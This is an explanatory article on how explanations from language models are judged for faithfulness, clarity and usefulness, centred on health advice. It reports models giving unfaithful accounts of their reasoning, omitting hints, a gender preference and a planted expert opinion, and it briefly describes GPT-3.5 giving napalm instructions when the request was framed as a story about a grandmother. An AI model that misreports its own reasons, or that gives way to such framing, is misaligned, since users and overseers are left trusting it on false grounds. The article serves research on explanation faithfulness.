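# How explanations from language models are judged: real reasons, clarity and use to the reader

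## What counts as an explanation from a language model

A language model produces text by predicting what is likely to come next, one piece at a time. Chatbots built on such models give advice and usually give reasons for it in fluent, ordinary prose. Judging those reasons is part of explainable AI, the field that tries to make the behaviour of AI systems understandable to their users. The reasons are harder to judge than the advice, because a reason can be medically sound and still have played no part in producing the answer.

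A misleading reason can do real harm in health advice, which many people now seek from chatbots. KFF (2026), a US health policy research organisation, polled 1,343 adults in February and March 2026 and found that 32% had used AI for health information or advice in the past year. Sixteen percent had used it to help decide whether to see a doctor. In KFF's next poll, in May, 29% reported using AI for health information at least monthly, up from 17% two years earlier.

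### A swollen calf

In an invented example, a user tells a chatbot that one calf has been swollen since a long flight and that a cousin suspects a blood clot. The reply recommends seeing a doctor today and cites the swelling and the flight. If the chatbot would have advised resting the leg and booking an appointment if the swelling lasted a week had the user not mentioned the cousin's suspicion, then that remark influenced the advice, but the reply omits it. The user can't tell this from the reply. A doctor would agree with the advice and accept both stated reasons, since swelling in one leg after hours of sitting can mean a clot in a deep vein.

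Remarks like the cousin's do affect real systems. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026), in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*, gave OpenAI's consumer health tool 60 written cases, each in 16 versions. Some versions added false reassurance ("My friend said it's nothing serious") or a false alarm. In borderline cases, where two adjacent levels of urgency were both reasonable, such a remark raised the share of replies with a shifted recommendation from 3.3% to 13.3%. Suspected deep vein thrombosis, the clot in the calf example, was one of the borderline cases. Most of the shifted replies stayed within safe bounds, and the remarks had no significant effect where only one level was correct. The study measured the recommended level of urgency, so it shows that the remarks influenced the recommendations but not how often the written explanations disclosed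 that influence.

### The terms

*AI Transparency in the Age of LLMs* (Liao and Vaughan, 2023) starts from a common definition of an explanation as "an answer to a why question." For a chatbot, that means text that gives a reason for its answer or advice. When the model writes that text about its own answer, it is called a *self-explanation*, as in the calf reply.

*Accuracy* concerns the advice alone: a doctor can check it without reading the reasons. *Faithfulness* is how far the explanation reports what in fact produced the answer. Matton, Ness and colleagues (2025), in *Walk the Talk?*, turn this into something measurable. They take each piece of information in a question, change or remove it while leaving the rest alone, and record how far the model's answers shift. That gives the information's causal effect. They also count how often the model's explanations imply that it mattered.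 Faithfulness on a question *x* is then the correlation between the two lists of numbers:

F(x) = PCC(CE(x, C), EE(x, C))

C is the set of pieces of information, CE is their causal effects, EE is the rates at which explanations treat them as influential, and PCC is the Pearson correlation coefficient. The score approaches 1 when explanations mention what mattered and leave out what didn't, and it is negative when they tend to do the reverse. The cousin's remark had a large effect but a mention rate of zero, so it would lower the calf reply's score.

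One of their medical exam questions produced a similar result. The question is about the long-term management of a 19-year-old who collapsed at cheerleading practice. Her mental state on arrival affected the answers of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 model, more than any other fact in the case (0.32), but the model's explanations never mentioned it. They almost always cited her vital signs and her refusal of treatment, whose effects were 0.10 or less. The faithfulness score was −0.27, with a wide margin of uncertainty (−0.75 to 0.22).

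*Plausibility* can be judged without access to the model. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, call an explanation plausible if it is "coherent with human reasoning and understanding." An explanation that cites swelling and a long flight easily meets this definition, because a doctor would give the same reasons. *Understandability* is how easily the intended reader can follow the text. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, counts it as part of plausibility, but health advice can be plausible to an expert and still be hard for its reader to understand. "Unilateral oedema following prolonged immobility" would convince a clinician, but most passengers wouldn't understand it.

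*Actionability* is how far the reader can use the explanation to decide what to do. The calf reply is somewhat actionable because it links a symptom to a visit today. It would be more actionable if it added that chest pain or breathlessness calls for an ambulance. Actionability is a property of the text and does not guarantee a good decision. Sun uses *utility* for whether the explanation actually helps people reach a goal, such as deciding more accurately.

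### Right or wrong advice, real or missing reasons

Accuracy and faithfulness vary independently, which gives four combinations. The replies below extend the invented example. In the wrong-advice row, a friend has told the user that the swelling is only a strain, and that remark influenced the model's advice.

| | Explanation includes what moved the model | Explanation leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
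| Right advice | See a doctor today, because the calf swelled after a flight and your cousin suspects a clot. | See a doctor today, because the calf swelled after a flight. |
| Wrong advice | Wait a week, because your friend thinks it is a strain. | Wait a week, because legs often swell on flights and recover. |

When a model gives correct advice with its real reasons, the user can weigh those reasons. A cousin's guess adds little medical information, and a user who sees it listed can discount it. But some readers would dismiss the whole reply because it mentioned the cousin, and stay at home. Faithful reasons can also be useless to the person who asked. Agarwal and colleagues imagine a student who wants to know the value of 5!, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to 5. If the model has memorised 120, saying so would be faithful but teach the student nothing, while writing out the multiplication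 would teach the method.

When the advice is right, an explanation that omits what influenced the model does no immediate harm, but it leaves the user wrongly believing that the model responds to swelling and flights. If the same calf swells after the next trip and the user doesn't mention the cousin, the model may advise resting the leg, and the user will have no particular reason to doubt it.

The reason an explanation leaves out may also be one the user would reject. Matton and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 a hundred times which of two candidates was better qualified as a nurse, a 54-year-old man or a 26-year-old woman, and it chose the woman 74% of the time. When they swapped the candidates' sexes and changed nothing else, it still chose the woman 70% of the time. Its explanations cited age, traits and skills, but never gender. An employer could find each answer defensible without learning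 that the model preferred women.

Wrong advice with its real reason at least gives the user a chance to catch the error, since a friend's opinion is no diagnosis. The chance depends on knowing a bad reason when one sees it. Ramaswamy and colleagues quote ChatGPT Health on an asthma attack that their physicians had graded an emergency. Its explanation noted raised carbon dioxide, "an early sign you're not ventilating well," and then set this aside because the patient was "still speaking in full sentences." In 28 of the 32 asthma responses the tool recommended less urgent care than the emergency department. A clinician would stop at the carbon dioxide. Many patients would take comfort from the full sentences. (Whether either remark reflected the real computation is a separate matter, which the study did not test.)

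Users have the least to go on when advice is wrong and comes with a convincing explanation that doesn't give the real reason. Agarwal and colleagues describe a hypothetical model that predicts epilepsy risk. Its explanation cites white blood cell count and serotonin, but the prediction is actually based on something like the number of days since the last appointment. A physician who recognises the stated factors as medically relevant may look no further. Following a system's wrong advice is called *over-reliance*, and lay readers seem more at risk of it. *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a Columbia DBMI article about a study of AI-assisted skin diagnosis, reports why the researchers think the groups differ. An expert can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas a less experienced user may treat the explanation itself as part of the evidence.

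### Why a stated reason may have played no part

When a user asks why a model gave some advice, the model runs again over the conversation, which now includes that advice, and produces words likely to follow. If it told a user with a swollen calf to see a doctor, the likely words are the reasons a doctor would give. Nothing in the procedure compares those words with the computation that produced the advice. *What Would Falsify It?* (Eftekharizadeh, 2026) describes the self-explanation as a separate computation that may never draw on whatever drove the decision. Training does not reward accurate reports of the model's own workings either. Agarwal and colleagues point out that models learn from human writing, and that developers then tune them on the judgements of human raters, who reward answers that seem coherent.

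A language model's explanation of how it reached an answer can differ from the computation that produced it. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes how one of the company's own Claude models added 36 and 59. One path inside the model approximated the sum while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked how it had reached 95, the model described the schoolbook method of carrying the 1. They suggest that it had learned to explain sums from explanations people wrote, but had to develop its own way of doing them. On a problem that required the square root of 0.64, however, the steps the model wrote matched the steps the researchers found inside it.

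Eftekharizadeh's own experiment closely resembles the example of the cousin's remark. Each multiple-choice question began with a sentence saying that a domain expert had chosen a particular answer, which was always wrong. This raised the rate of choosing that answer by 64 to 68 percentage points in three small open models. The models then had to explain their choices. The explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of items for three of the four models tested, and in 6.4% for the fourth. The omission alone doesn't show whether the computation that produced the explanation ignored the expert's opinion or used it without naming it, but the explanation is incomplete for the reader in both cases.

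An explanation written after an answer cannot have influenced it, but a *chain of thought*, the step-by-step reasoning a model writes out before or with its answer, might. Sun sets out the difference formally, using *x* for the question, *y* for the answer, *z* for the explanation and *r* for the chain of thought. If the answer comes first, the model draws *y* from p(y | x) and then *z* from p(z | x, y). With a chain of thought, the model draws *r* from p(r | x) and then *y* from p(y | x, r), so the answer is conditioned on the written reasoning.

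That dependence can be strong. *Can Large Language Models Represent Urban Publics?* (2026) found, in an experiment on affordable housing, that asking for a rationale before the answer changed between a fifth and more than a third of the models' main choices. A user who asks about their calf and requests reasons first may therefore get different advice, which makes the reasons a poor guide to what the model would have recommended without them. Reasons written first may also be incomplete. Anthropic sees "no specific reason" why a reported chain of thought must reflect the true reasoning, and a cousin's remark could push every written step towards a clot without being mentioned in any of them.

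Self-explanations can still have some value as evidence. A *counterfactual explanation* describes a change to the input that would have changed the model's answer, so anyone can check it by making that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models more often proposed edits that changed their decisions, but it warns against treating such explanations as direct access to a model's internal reasoning.

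### Tools that mark the input

Older explanation methods score each part of the input by how much it contributes to the output and highlight the highest-scoring parts, without using the model's own account. The simplest methods, as Sun describes them, delete or replace one word at a time and measure how the output changes. LIME (Local Interpretable Model-Agnostic Explanations) builds a simple, readable model that approximates the complex one for inputs similar to the one being explained, and uses the simple model to determine each word's importance. SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), which is based on game theory, estimates how much the output changes when a word is added to various combinations of the other words, and averages the results. For images, the scores are shown as a heat map. In the skin-diagnosis study described in MIT IMES's *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based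 on user expertise*, some participants saw a heat map over the important regions of the picture and others read a language model's explanation in plain words.

If the part about the cousin influenced the model, a method of this kind would probably highlight "cousin" or "clot". The scores come from measurements on the model, so an influence can't be left out merely because it would read oddly in a sentence. But a highlight gives only a limited explanation, because the user has to guess whether the model gave weight to the cousin's judgement or just reacted to the word "clot". Scores for single words also miss combinations, as Sun notes, and in the calf case the swelling matters largely because it followed a flight.

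The scores are approximations too, and researchers have argued for years over whether one popular kind, based on how heavily a model weights each word internally, is faithful at all. Even seeing a model's full mechanism does not always help the reader. Liao and Vaughan cite earlier work in which showing people the insides of a simple linear regression made them worse at spotting its mistakes, apparently because they had too much to take in.

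### Where the views part

Liao and Vaughan say an explanation should at least be faithful to how the model works, understandable to the person who receives it and useful for that person's purposes. Few researchers would reject any of these criteria, but opinions differ on which matters most and whether doing well on one can make up for doing badly on another. Agarwal and colleagues, for instance, hold that explanations in medicine, law and finance must not sacrifice faithfulness, but that a tutoring program may reasonably put plausibility first.

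The disputes are about whether the reasons are real, whether the reader understands them, and whether they improve the reader's decisions. The calf reply gives an incomplete account of the real reasons but is easy to understand. Its immediate effect on decisions is good, because the user rightly sees a doctor today. Its later effect may be worse, because the user boards the next flight with a mistaken idea of what the model responds to.

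## The view that an explanation must give the model's real reasons

Some researchers hold that an explanation, however clear and sensible, fails if it does not report what produced the answer. They would fault the reply about the swollen calf for not mentioning the cousin, even though a doctor would accept everything in it.

### Where the distinction came from

In *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) trace the phrase "faithful interpretability" to a paper from 1985. Later researchers used "fidelity", "accountability" or "transparency" to mean more or less the same thing, and some had already contrasted faithfulness with plausibility. Jacovi and Goldberg complained that most papers on explanation methods didn't make clear which of these two properties was being measured. They asked researchers to name the one they meant and to evaluate each separately.

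Jacovi and Goldberg argued that nobody's opinion of an explanation should count towards its faithfulness. Anyone who could tell by reading whether an explanation matched the model would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Better decisions by users don't prove faithfulness either. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a tool that highlights random content words when the model is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would trust the answers with the nicer-looking highlights and so do better at their task, even though the highlights had nothing to do with how the model reached its answers.

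They worried that a judge might read a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with an explanation, and wrongly believe that the explanation reflects the model's reasoning. In such a case, they wrote, a plausible but unfaithful explanation "may be the worst-case scenario".

Agarwal and colleagues hold that training rewards plausible answers. They suspect that tuning models on human ratings also makes them less likely to explain their answers faithfully, though they infer this from how the training works and did not test it. They call faithfulness "non-negotiable" where the stakes are high.

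In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) extend the argument to the chain of thought and set three conditions for a faithful one. Its steps must be sound by the standards of the subject. The answer must depend on those steps; a step is irrelevant if replacing it with its opposite would not change the answer. The chain must also include all the relevant causes of the answer, though it need not match the model's internal computation piece by piece.

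The soundness requirement fits poorly with the older definition, because Jacovi and Goldberg want explanations of wrong answers as much as of right ones. If a chatbot advises waiting a week because a friend thinks the calf is strained, and says so, it has accurately reported a bad reason. Barez and colleagues would have to call that explanation unfaithful. But a user needs this explanation to reject the advice, so the case for faithfulness is stronger without the soundness condition.

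### The argument and its weak points

Supporters of this view argue that people take a stated reason as evidence of what the system responds to and when it might go wrong. A reason that had no part in producing the answer doesn't provide that evidence, so a reader who finds it convincing trusts the system on false grounds. A more convincing reason therefore does more harm. Barez and colleagues call misplaced trust "the core problem."

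People who build or check AI systems seem to read reasons this way. Barez and colleagues collected 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and had a language model, GPT-4o, sort them. When the team sorted 100 papers by hand, they agreed with GPT-4o on 83. In 244 of the 1,000 papers, the researchers presented written-out reasoning as making their own models or datasets interpretable. In 16 of 42 medical papers, researchers treated it as a route to interpretability. Barez and colleagues illustrate the possible harm with a hypothetical self-driving car whose vision system detects a cyclist but classifies it as a static sign. If the car's written reasoning is "no obstacles ahead," engineers will look for the wrong fault.

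A lay reader who is told that a swollen leg could be a blood clot "because it swelled after a long flight" may take this as a fact about blood clots and give no thought to the chatbot. For that reader, the reason is good evidence about the leg, whatever happened inside the model. The argument that an explanation must give the model's real reasons applies to them only if they later rely on the chatbot again.

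An invented reason can mislead people about how a system will behave, as an example from Agarwal and colleagues shows. GPT-3.5 refused a request for instructions for making napalm and named "produce" and "napalm" as the important words. Anyone who believed this would have expected a refusal whenever those words appeared. But the model complied when the request came inside a story about a late grandmother who had worked in a napalm factory.

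An invented reason can still predict behaviour. A chatbot that has learned from medical writing may usually recommend urgent care for a leg that swells after a flight, even if it composes its explanation separately. Hatherley, Aastrup Munch and Bjerring (2025) make a related point about tools such as LIME in *In defence of post-hoc explanations in medical AI*, citing a study in which such explanations helped users predict how a model's outputs would change with its inputs. Those explanations are based on measurements of the model, whereas a self-explanation need not be. An invented reason is therefore some evidence of how a model will behave, but the reader has no way to find out how strong that evidence is.

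Leaving out a real reason also differs from inventing a false one. Many researchers test chains of thought by planting a hint in the question and checking whether the model mentions it. Mehta (2025) did this in over 9,000 cases in *Can We Trust AI Explanations?*. Zaman and Srivastava object in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* that a chain without the hint may be incomplete but not unfaithful, since any short account of a computation spread across a whole network has to omit something. In the calf reply, the swelling and the flight may have influenced the model too. The objection is therefore a fair defence of the reasons the reply gives, but it doesn't help a reader who assumes that the list is complete. If the cousin's remark decided the matter, leaving it out misleads that reader as badly as a false reason would.

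Readers may also misunderstand a chain of thought that contains all the model's real reasons. Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025), in *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, measured which steps in a model's written reasoning influenced later steps, then asked people to identify them. Participants were right 29% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. On questions where participants largely agreed, the majority answer was right only 42% of the time.

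Whether a more convincing invented reason does more harm depends on how often the advice is wrong. Suppose a convincing explanation makes users more likely to follow advice, by the same amount whether the advice is right or wrong. If nine answers in ten are right, the extra persuasion does net harm only when the harm from following a wrong answer is more than nine times the benefit of following a right one. For a system that is right 99 times in 100, the harm would have to be more than 99 times the benefit. False reassurance in an emergency could be that harmful, but most health questions are not emergencies.

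People may not trust an explanation much more when the reason it gives is better. Hatherley and colleagues, setting out the critics' evidence, cite a study in which people reported about as much trust in explanations with no informative content as in genuine ones. If so, a clumsy invented reason could be nearly as dangerous as a polished one.

### People misreport their own reasons too

Human advisers do not reliably report their real reasons. Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, concluded that people may have little or no direct access to their own higher mental processes. In one of their experiments, passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of stockings was best. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, and nobody mentioned its position when asked why. Barez and colleagues describe language models that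 similarly favoured an answer because of its place in a list and never mentioned its place.

Hatherley and colleagues conclude that critics hold machines to a higher standard than doctors. Experts often give explanations that don't match how they reached their judgements, and patients rely on those explanations anyway.

The comparison with human self-report is weaker than it looks. Other psychologists disputed how general Nisbett and Wilson's finding was, and a reanalysis of a related experiment found signs that people did have some access to their reasons. More importantly, a patient listening to a doctor has a lifetime's experience of how people rationalise, whereas Levy and colleagues' participants had little success reading a model's reasoning. A higher standard is also easier to apply to a model, because researchers can ask it the same question a hundred times with the detail about the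 cousin and a hundred times without it, which nobody can do with a doctor. Human self-report shows that advice can be useful without faithful reasons, but an unfaithful reason is still not good evidence about the adviser.

### Checking a reason on its merits

An explanation can give sound reasons for an answer even if those reasons did not produce it. For example, a model might copy a correct diagnosis from similar past cases and then explain it from textbook medicine. Barez and colleagues acknowledge that some researchers see no great problem with this, because the textbook explanation still helps a doctor verify the diagnosis. In *Living with Uncertainty*, Peters (2024) defends a similar position for science. He argues that explanations can supply public reasons for accepting an opaque system's output even when people are unsure what caused it, and that human research also involves some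 unavoidable uncertainty about conclusions.

This objection seems right for a single decision that someone competent can check. If a doctor can confirm that the calf needs a scan, the cousin's influence on the chatbot makes no difference to the patient that day.

A justification that isn't the real reason works less well for the next decision. Hatherley and colleagues, who defend imperfect explanations, concede this with an example. A manager turns down a technical improvement and cites the budget, but is really worried about how the change would affect their own role. Lack of money is a good justification, but a colleague who found the money would still be refused. The user with the swollen calf has the same problem after the next flight.

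The objection also assumes that the reader can check the reasons, which lay readers often can't. Even a list of true reasons can mislead if the model has left out the reasons against its conclusion.

### Reasons too long to read

A complete account of what a model did would be useless to almost everyone. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, whom Hatherley and colleagues quote, points out that a completely faithful explanation would equal the model. Agarwal and colleagues accept that faithful explanations may be too complex for users to follow. Jacovi and Goldberg go further and call strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn." Any explanation approximates the model and so loses information, and a determined critic will always find an input on which it fails.

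They therefore proposed treating faithfulness as a matter of degree. They asked for measures that would show when a method is faithful enough to be useful, which might be only for certain tasks or kinds of input. They left the details to later research.

The objection is much weaker on a graded view of faithfulness. The user with the swollen calf doesn't need a description of millions of numerical weights, only to be told that the chatbot also took account of the cousin's suspicion. The difficulty remains when an answer depends on forty small influences and no large one. Someone then has to choose which to mention, and faithfulness alone doesn't determine which ones the reader can do without.

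### Tested accuracy in place of explanations

Some researchers share the distrust of plausible explanations but don't think better ones are the remedy. Marzyeh Ghassemi, Lauren Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam argued in 2021 that medicine should rely on thorough validation of AI systems across diverse groups of patients, and should not use current explanation methods to justify individual outputs. In a talk described in the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, Ghassemi, a computer scientist at MIT, said that transparency can make matters worse, and cited the experiment in which seeing inside a simple model made people worse at spotting its mistakes.

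This side has a strong precedent in medicine. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for nearly a century without knowing how it worked, and lithium has steadied patients' moods for decades although its mechanism remains uncertain. *The Allure of Simplicity* (Grote, 2023) describes the principle that philosophers have drawn from such cases, which is that a drug or model may be opaque once trials have established that it is reliable and benefits patients.

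Explanations that seemed good have also done harm. Surgeons long preferred radical mastectomy because a theory of breast cancer implied that removing more tissue would make recurrence less likely. A demand for reasons would have favoured the surgeons, and it took outcome data from clinical trials to show that their theory was false.

The analogy with drugs has limits. Unlike aspirin, a chatbot can give a false account of how it works. Tablets are also much the same each time, whereas the triage study of ChatGPT Health found that a friend's passing remark can change the chatbot's advice. A drug trial covers a stated use in a stated group of patients, but people ask chatbots about anything. Ghassemi herself worries that a system that once tested well may suddenly give wrong predictions when conditions change, for example when a new disease appears.

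Thorough validation is also rare. Marconi and Cabitza (2025) report that fewer than 4% of machine-learning studies in leading medical informatics journals tested the model on outside data. A patient who relies on tested accuracy instead of explanations may therefore find that the model was never tested this way.

People may also ignore a system that has passed its tests. *To explain or not to explain?* (Amann, Vetter and colleagues, 2022) examines software that listens to emergency calls in Copenhagen and alerts the dispatcher to a likely cardiac arrest. On past recordings, it recognised more arrests than dispatchers did, and faster. In a randomised trial, however, dispatchers who saw the alerts didn't recognise a significantly greater share of arrests than those who didn't see them. They knew how well the software performed but rarely acted on its alerts adequately. This may be because the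 software didn't show what in the call had triggered an alert. But it also raised many false alarms, and the trial didn't include a version with explanations, so the results can't show whether reasons would have helped.

Validation seems the better basis for deciding whether to offer a system at all, but it is less helpful to a user judging one particular answer. If a chatbot is right 95% of the time, the user can't tell from that figure whether a given answer is wrong, but knowing the model's real reason for it might help. Users will also keep asking chatbots "why?", and chatbots will keep answering, so someone still has to decide how to judge those explanations.

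### What evidence would count

The most direct test would give every reader the same advice but vary the reasons. One group would see the influences that researchers had measured in the model, another would see invented reasons that readers found equally convincing, and a third would see only the advice. The editorial *Explainable artificial intelligence for trustworthy and human-centric healthcare* recommends part of this design. It suggests comparing people's performance with and without explanations while keeping the AI's predictions the same, and counting how often people accept good advice and reject bad advice.

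The view gains support if readers who see the real reasons reject more of the wrong advice without rejecting more of the right advice, or if they predict the system's next answer better. It is weaker if invented reasons help them just as much, and weaker still if real reasons lead them to dismiss good advice. If readers who see no reasons do as well as everyone else, the case for relying on validation becomes much stronger.

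A developer or regulator who wants to know whether a hiring model favours women, or whether a triage tool is influenced by a relative's opinion, needs the model's real reasons even if no patient could use them. Results for lay readers therefore wouldn't show what every reader needs from an explanation.

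## The views that judge an explanation by its reader

Someone who asks a chatbot about a swollen calf usually wants to learn about the calf rather than about the chatbot. Many researchers therefore judge an explanation by its effect on the reader, but they disagree about which effect matters. Some ask whether the reader understands the explanation, and others ask whether it helps the reader make a better decision.

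### Why this and not that

The case for judging an explanation by whether its reader understands it rests on decades of research into how people explain things to each other. Miller (2017), in *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science. He complained that most researchers in explainable AI relied on their own intuitions about what makes a good explanation, although the people who know a system best are badly placed to judge what helps a layperson.

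One of Miller's main findings is that everyday explanations are *contrastive*. People who ask why something happened want to know why it happened instead of something else they had in mind. Philosophers call the event the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. Jacovi and Goldberg give an example in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020). "Elmo drank the water because he was thirsty" is a good answer if someone wondered why Elmo drank anything, but it doesn't help if they wondered why he drank water instead of tea.

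*Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) quotes the philosopher Peter Lipton's rule for picking the right reason, which is to cite a cause of the fact that has no counterpart in the case of the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. Suppose the user with the swollen calf asks, "Why see a doctor today?" If they are thinking of resting the leg instead, the useful reason is that a clot can travel to the lungs. If they are thinking of calling an ambulance, the useful reason is that they have no chest pain or breathlessness. If they suspect a strain, it helps to hear that the leg swelled after hours of sitting and without an injury. A chatbot that guesses the wrong foil gives a true reason that doesn't answer the user's question.

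Contrastive explanations differ from counterfactual ones, which patients tend to like. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (2024) notes that people often confuse the two, and argues that it is best to contrast an answer with the reader's own line of thought. "If the leg hadn't swollen, I would have advised rest" is counterfactual, while "A strain usually follows an injury, and you haven't had one" is contrastive and corrects a mistake the reader may be making.

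The philosopher David-Hillel Ruben doubted that causal explanations are always contrastive, meaning that they explain why one thing happened rather than another. He also thought that older theories could account for them even if they all are. The dispute matters little for a chatbot, because whoever is right, it helps to know which alternative the user has in mind.

### Relevance, brevity and plain words

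Any event has countless causes, but people expect to hear only one or two. In Miller's example, a faulty seal is a better explanation for the explosion of the space shuttle Challenger than oxygen in the atmosphere. The oxygen was certainly a cause and the seal only a likely one, but the seal is the better explanation because everyone already knew about the oxygen.

Miller connects this to the philosopher Paul Grice's rules for cooperative conversation. Speakers should say only what they believe and have evidence for, give as much information as the listener needs and no more, stay relevant, and be clear, brief and orderly. Rubrics for lay readers rely on raters being able to check much of this from the text alone.

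Irrelevant detail can weaken the influence of relevant facts on a reader's judgment. In an experiment that Miller describes, Tetlock and Boettger asked people to predict a student's grades from his weekly hours of study, either 3 or 31. People who also read irrelevant facts about him made less extreme predictions in both cases. The effect disappeared in a follow-up study when the researchers said they had picked the facts at random, which suggests that readers normally assume everything in a message matters. Similarly, a paragraph about compression socks could make a suspected clot sound less urgent.

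Shortening an explanation can make it less informative, though. Kulesza and colleagues, whose study is also in Miller's review, varied the explanations that came with song recommendations. Explanations that were both correct and complete gave people the most accurate picture of how the system worked, but took more effort to read. Participants least liked explanations that were correct but left out causes, and they asked for clarification of those most often.

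### Four explanations of a headache

Woodcock, Mittelstadt and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Explanations on Layperson Trust*, tested some of these ideas on symptom checkers, the health chatbots that came before today's language models. They found that the developers of ten commercial checkers had chosen the kind of explanation in advance, and that it was usually one sentence long.

In one study, 750 healthy people in the UK watched a three-minute video of a chatbot consultation. It ended in a diagnosis of either migraine or temporal arteritis, a rare inflammation of arteries in the head that needs urgent care. Each participant saw one of four kinds of explanation.

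| Kind of explanation | Reason given for the migraine diagnosis |
|---|---|
| Input influence | The headache came on slowly and the patient feels nauseous. |
| Social proof | 8,217 people with the same symptoms had migraine. |
| Counterfactual | Without the nausea, the chatbot would have suggested a tension headache. |
| None | No reason. |

The researchers expected people to prefer the counterfactual version because it answers a "why" question. Participants answered twelve questions about their faith in the system, willingness to rely on it, satisfaction and comprehension. The kind of explanation made no significant difference for migraine (P = .65). The researchers called the result for temporal arteritis marginally significant, but its P value of .09 is above the usual threshold of .05.

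The disease mattered more. Among people who read a counterfactual explanation, for instance, those in the migraine group reported better comprehension than those in the temporal arteritis group. The explanation for temporal arteritis said that the chatbot would have suggested migraine without the scalp and jaw pain. Woodcock and colleagues think this did not help people who were worried about something else, such as a stroke. Of the 195 participants who left comments, 59 feared that the chatbot had missed a more serious disease.

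That reading fits the theory of foils, but the experiment doesn't confirm it, because nobody asked the participants which diseases they had in mind. People who saw no explanation also comprehended migraine better, so familiarity with the disease may account for the gap. But they too had watched a long consultation about the symptoms, which may itself have served as an explanation.

A more basic problem is that the study used trust as its measure of a good explanation, so a persuasive explanation of a wrong diagnosis would have scored well. Woodcock and colleagues themselves point out that the symptom checker's explanation is meant to win enough trust for users to follow its instructions, while users want to know what is causing their symptoms.

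### The right to understand

There is also a legal and ethical case for judging an explanation by whether its reader understands it. Ankolekar (2026), in *The Right to Understand in Health Care AI*, describes a radiologist whose software gives an 87% probability that a lung nodule is malignant and highlights part of the scan. Her patient asks why the computer thinks it's cancer, and the radiologist realises that the software has given her a conclusion but no reasons she can pass on.

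Ankolekar argues that two EU laws give patients grounds to ask for explanations, but that neither specifies what a meaningful explanation requires in clinical practice. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) entitles people to meaningful information about the logic of decisions that a machine makes alone. In medicine a clinician usually makes the final decision, so the human oversight that protects patients may also weaken their claim to an explanation.

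The AI Act, which entered into force in 2024, adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. This right is narrower than Ankolekar's summary suggests. The official text, in the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, covers decisions that an organisation takes about a person with the help of a high-risk system listed in Annex III. Much medical AI counts as high-risk under the rules on medical devices instead, so it may fall outside this right. A chatbot's advice to see a doctor isn't a decision about the user, so the user with the swollen calf probably has no right to an explanation under either law.

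Judges have said more about what "meaningful" requires when decisions are fully automated. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a case before the Court of Justice of the European Union, a mobile operator had refused a woman a €10-a-month contract because of an automated credit score. According to the Austrian court that referred the case, the information she was given about her score suggested good credit. The EU court held that she was entitled to a concise and intelligible explanation of the procedure and principles "actually applied" to her data. A mathematical formula or a description of every step would not be enough, but telling her how far different data would have changed the result might be. The court thus required the real reasons, stated clearly, mainly so that she could use them to contest the decision.

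*Consumers' right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026), a position paper from the European consumer organisation BEUC, asks the EU to issue guidelines interpreting Article 86 in the same way. It argues that people need to learn enough to recognise a possible breach of their rights and decide whether to complain.

Ankolekar argues on ethical grounds that an explanation fails if the patient can't use it. Between 22% and 58% of EU citizens report difficulty with the health information they need, and extra technical detail can overwhelm patients, who then defer to the doctor. Ankolekar suggests an explanation for patients could cover four things: what the system recommends and for which decision, how confident it is and what that means in practice, its main known limitations, and the alternatives. Researchers could then check whether patients can answer questions about these points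 after the consultation.

### Judging by the decision

A stricter test is whether the explanation changes what people do. In *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, Orgad, Barez and colleagues (2026) apply this test to all research on how AI models work. They call a finding actionable if it guides actions that people wouldn't otherwise have taken and that serve some purpose beyond the research itself. By that measure, a user who would have seen a doctor about the calf anyway gains nothing from the explanation, however well they understand it. For ordinary users, the relevant actions are mainly trusting the system's output or overriding it. Orgad and colleagues want researchers to measure human performance directly, because earlier experiments on decisions found that explanations don't reliably improve it.

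*From Plausible to Actionable*, an opinion paper by Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026), applies this idea to self-explanations, the explanations that language models give of their own answers. They use plausibility and faithfulness in the usual senses, and define actionability as an explanation's ability to help people make better-informed decisions and take effective action. This definition covers what readers go on to do as well as whether the text contains usable instructions. They conclude that self-explanations are highly plausible and "questionably faithful" but could still be highly actionable.

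They give several reasons why plausibility isn't enough. Plausibility depends on who is judging, since technical vocabulary may convince a lay reader while a doctor notices the flawed reasoning. Researchers often score it by comparing the model's explanation with a single human one, which penalises other explanations that are just as valid. People often find a model's explanation persuasive even when its answer is wrong.

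An explanation can be faithful to a model's decision process and still be too technical for the reader or irrelevant to their task. Faithfulness is also hard to establish, because a model can give different answers to the same question on different runs, and removing a comma can change its answer. A tester who changes the input therefore can't easily tell whether the answer changed for a relevant reason.

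Herrewijnen and colleagues still treat faithfulness as a precondition, writing that "an unfaithful explanation cannot be safely acted upon." They also recommend that people weigh self-explanations as arguments, not treat them as faithful accounts of the model's reasoning. These positions seem to conflict, but they are compatible if faithfulness matters only when the reader can't check the argument. A doctor can often check it, but a lay user often can't.

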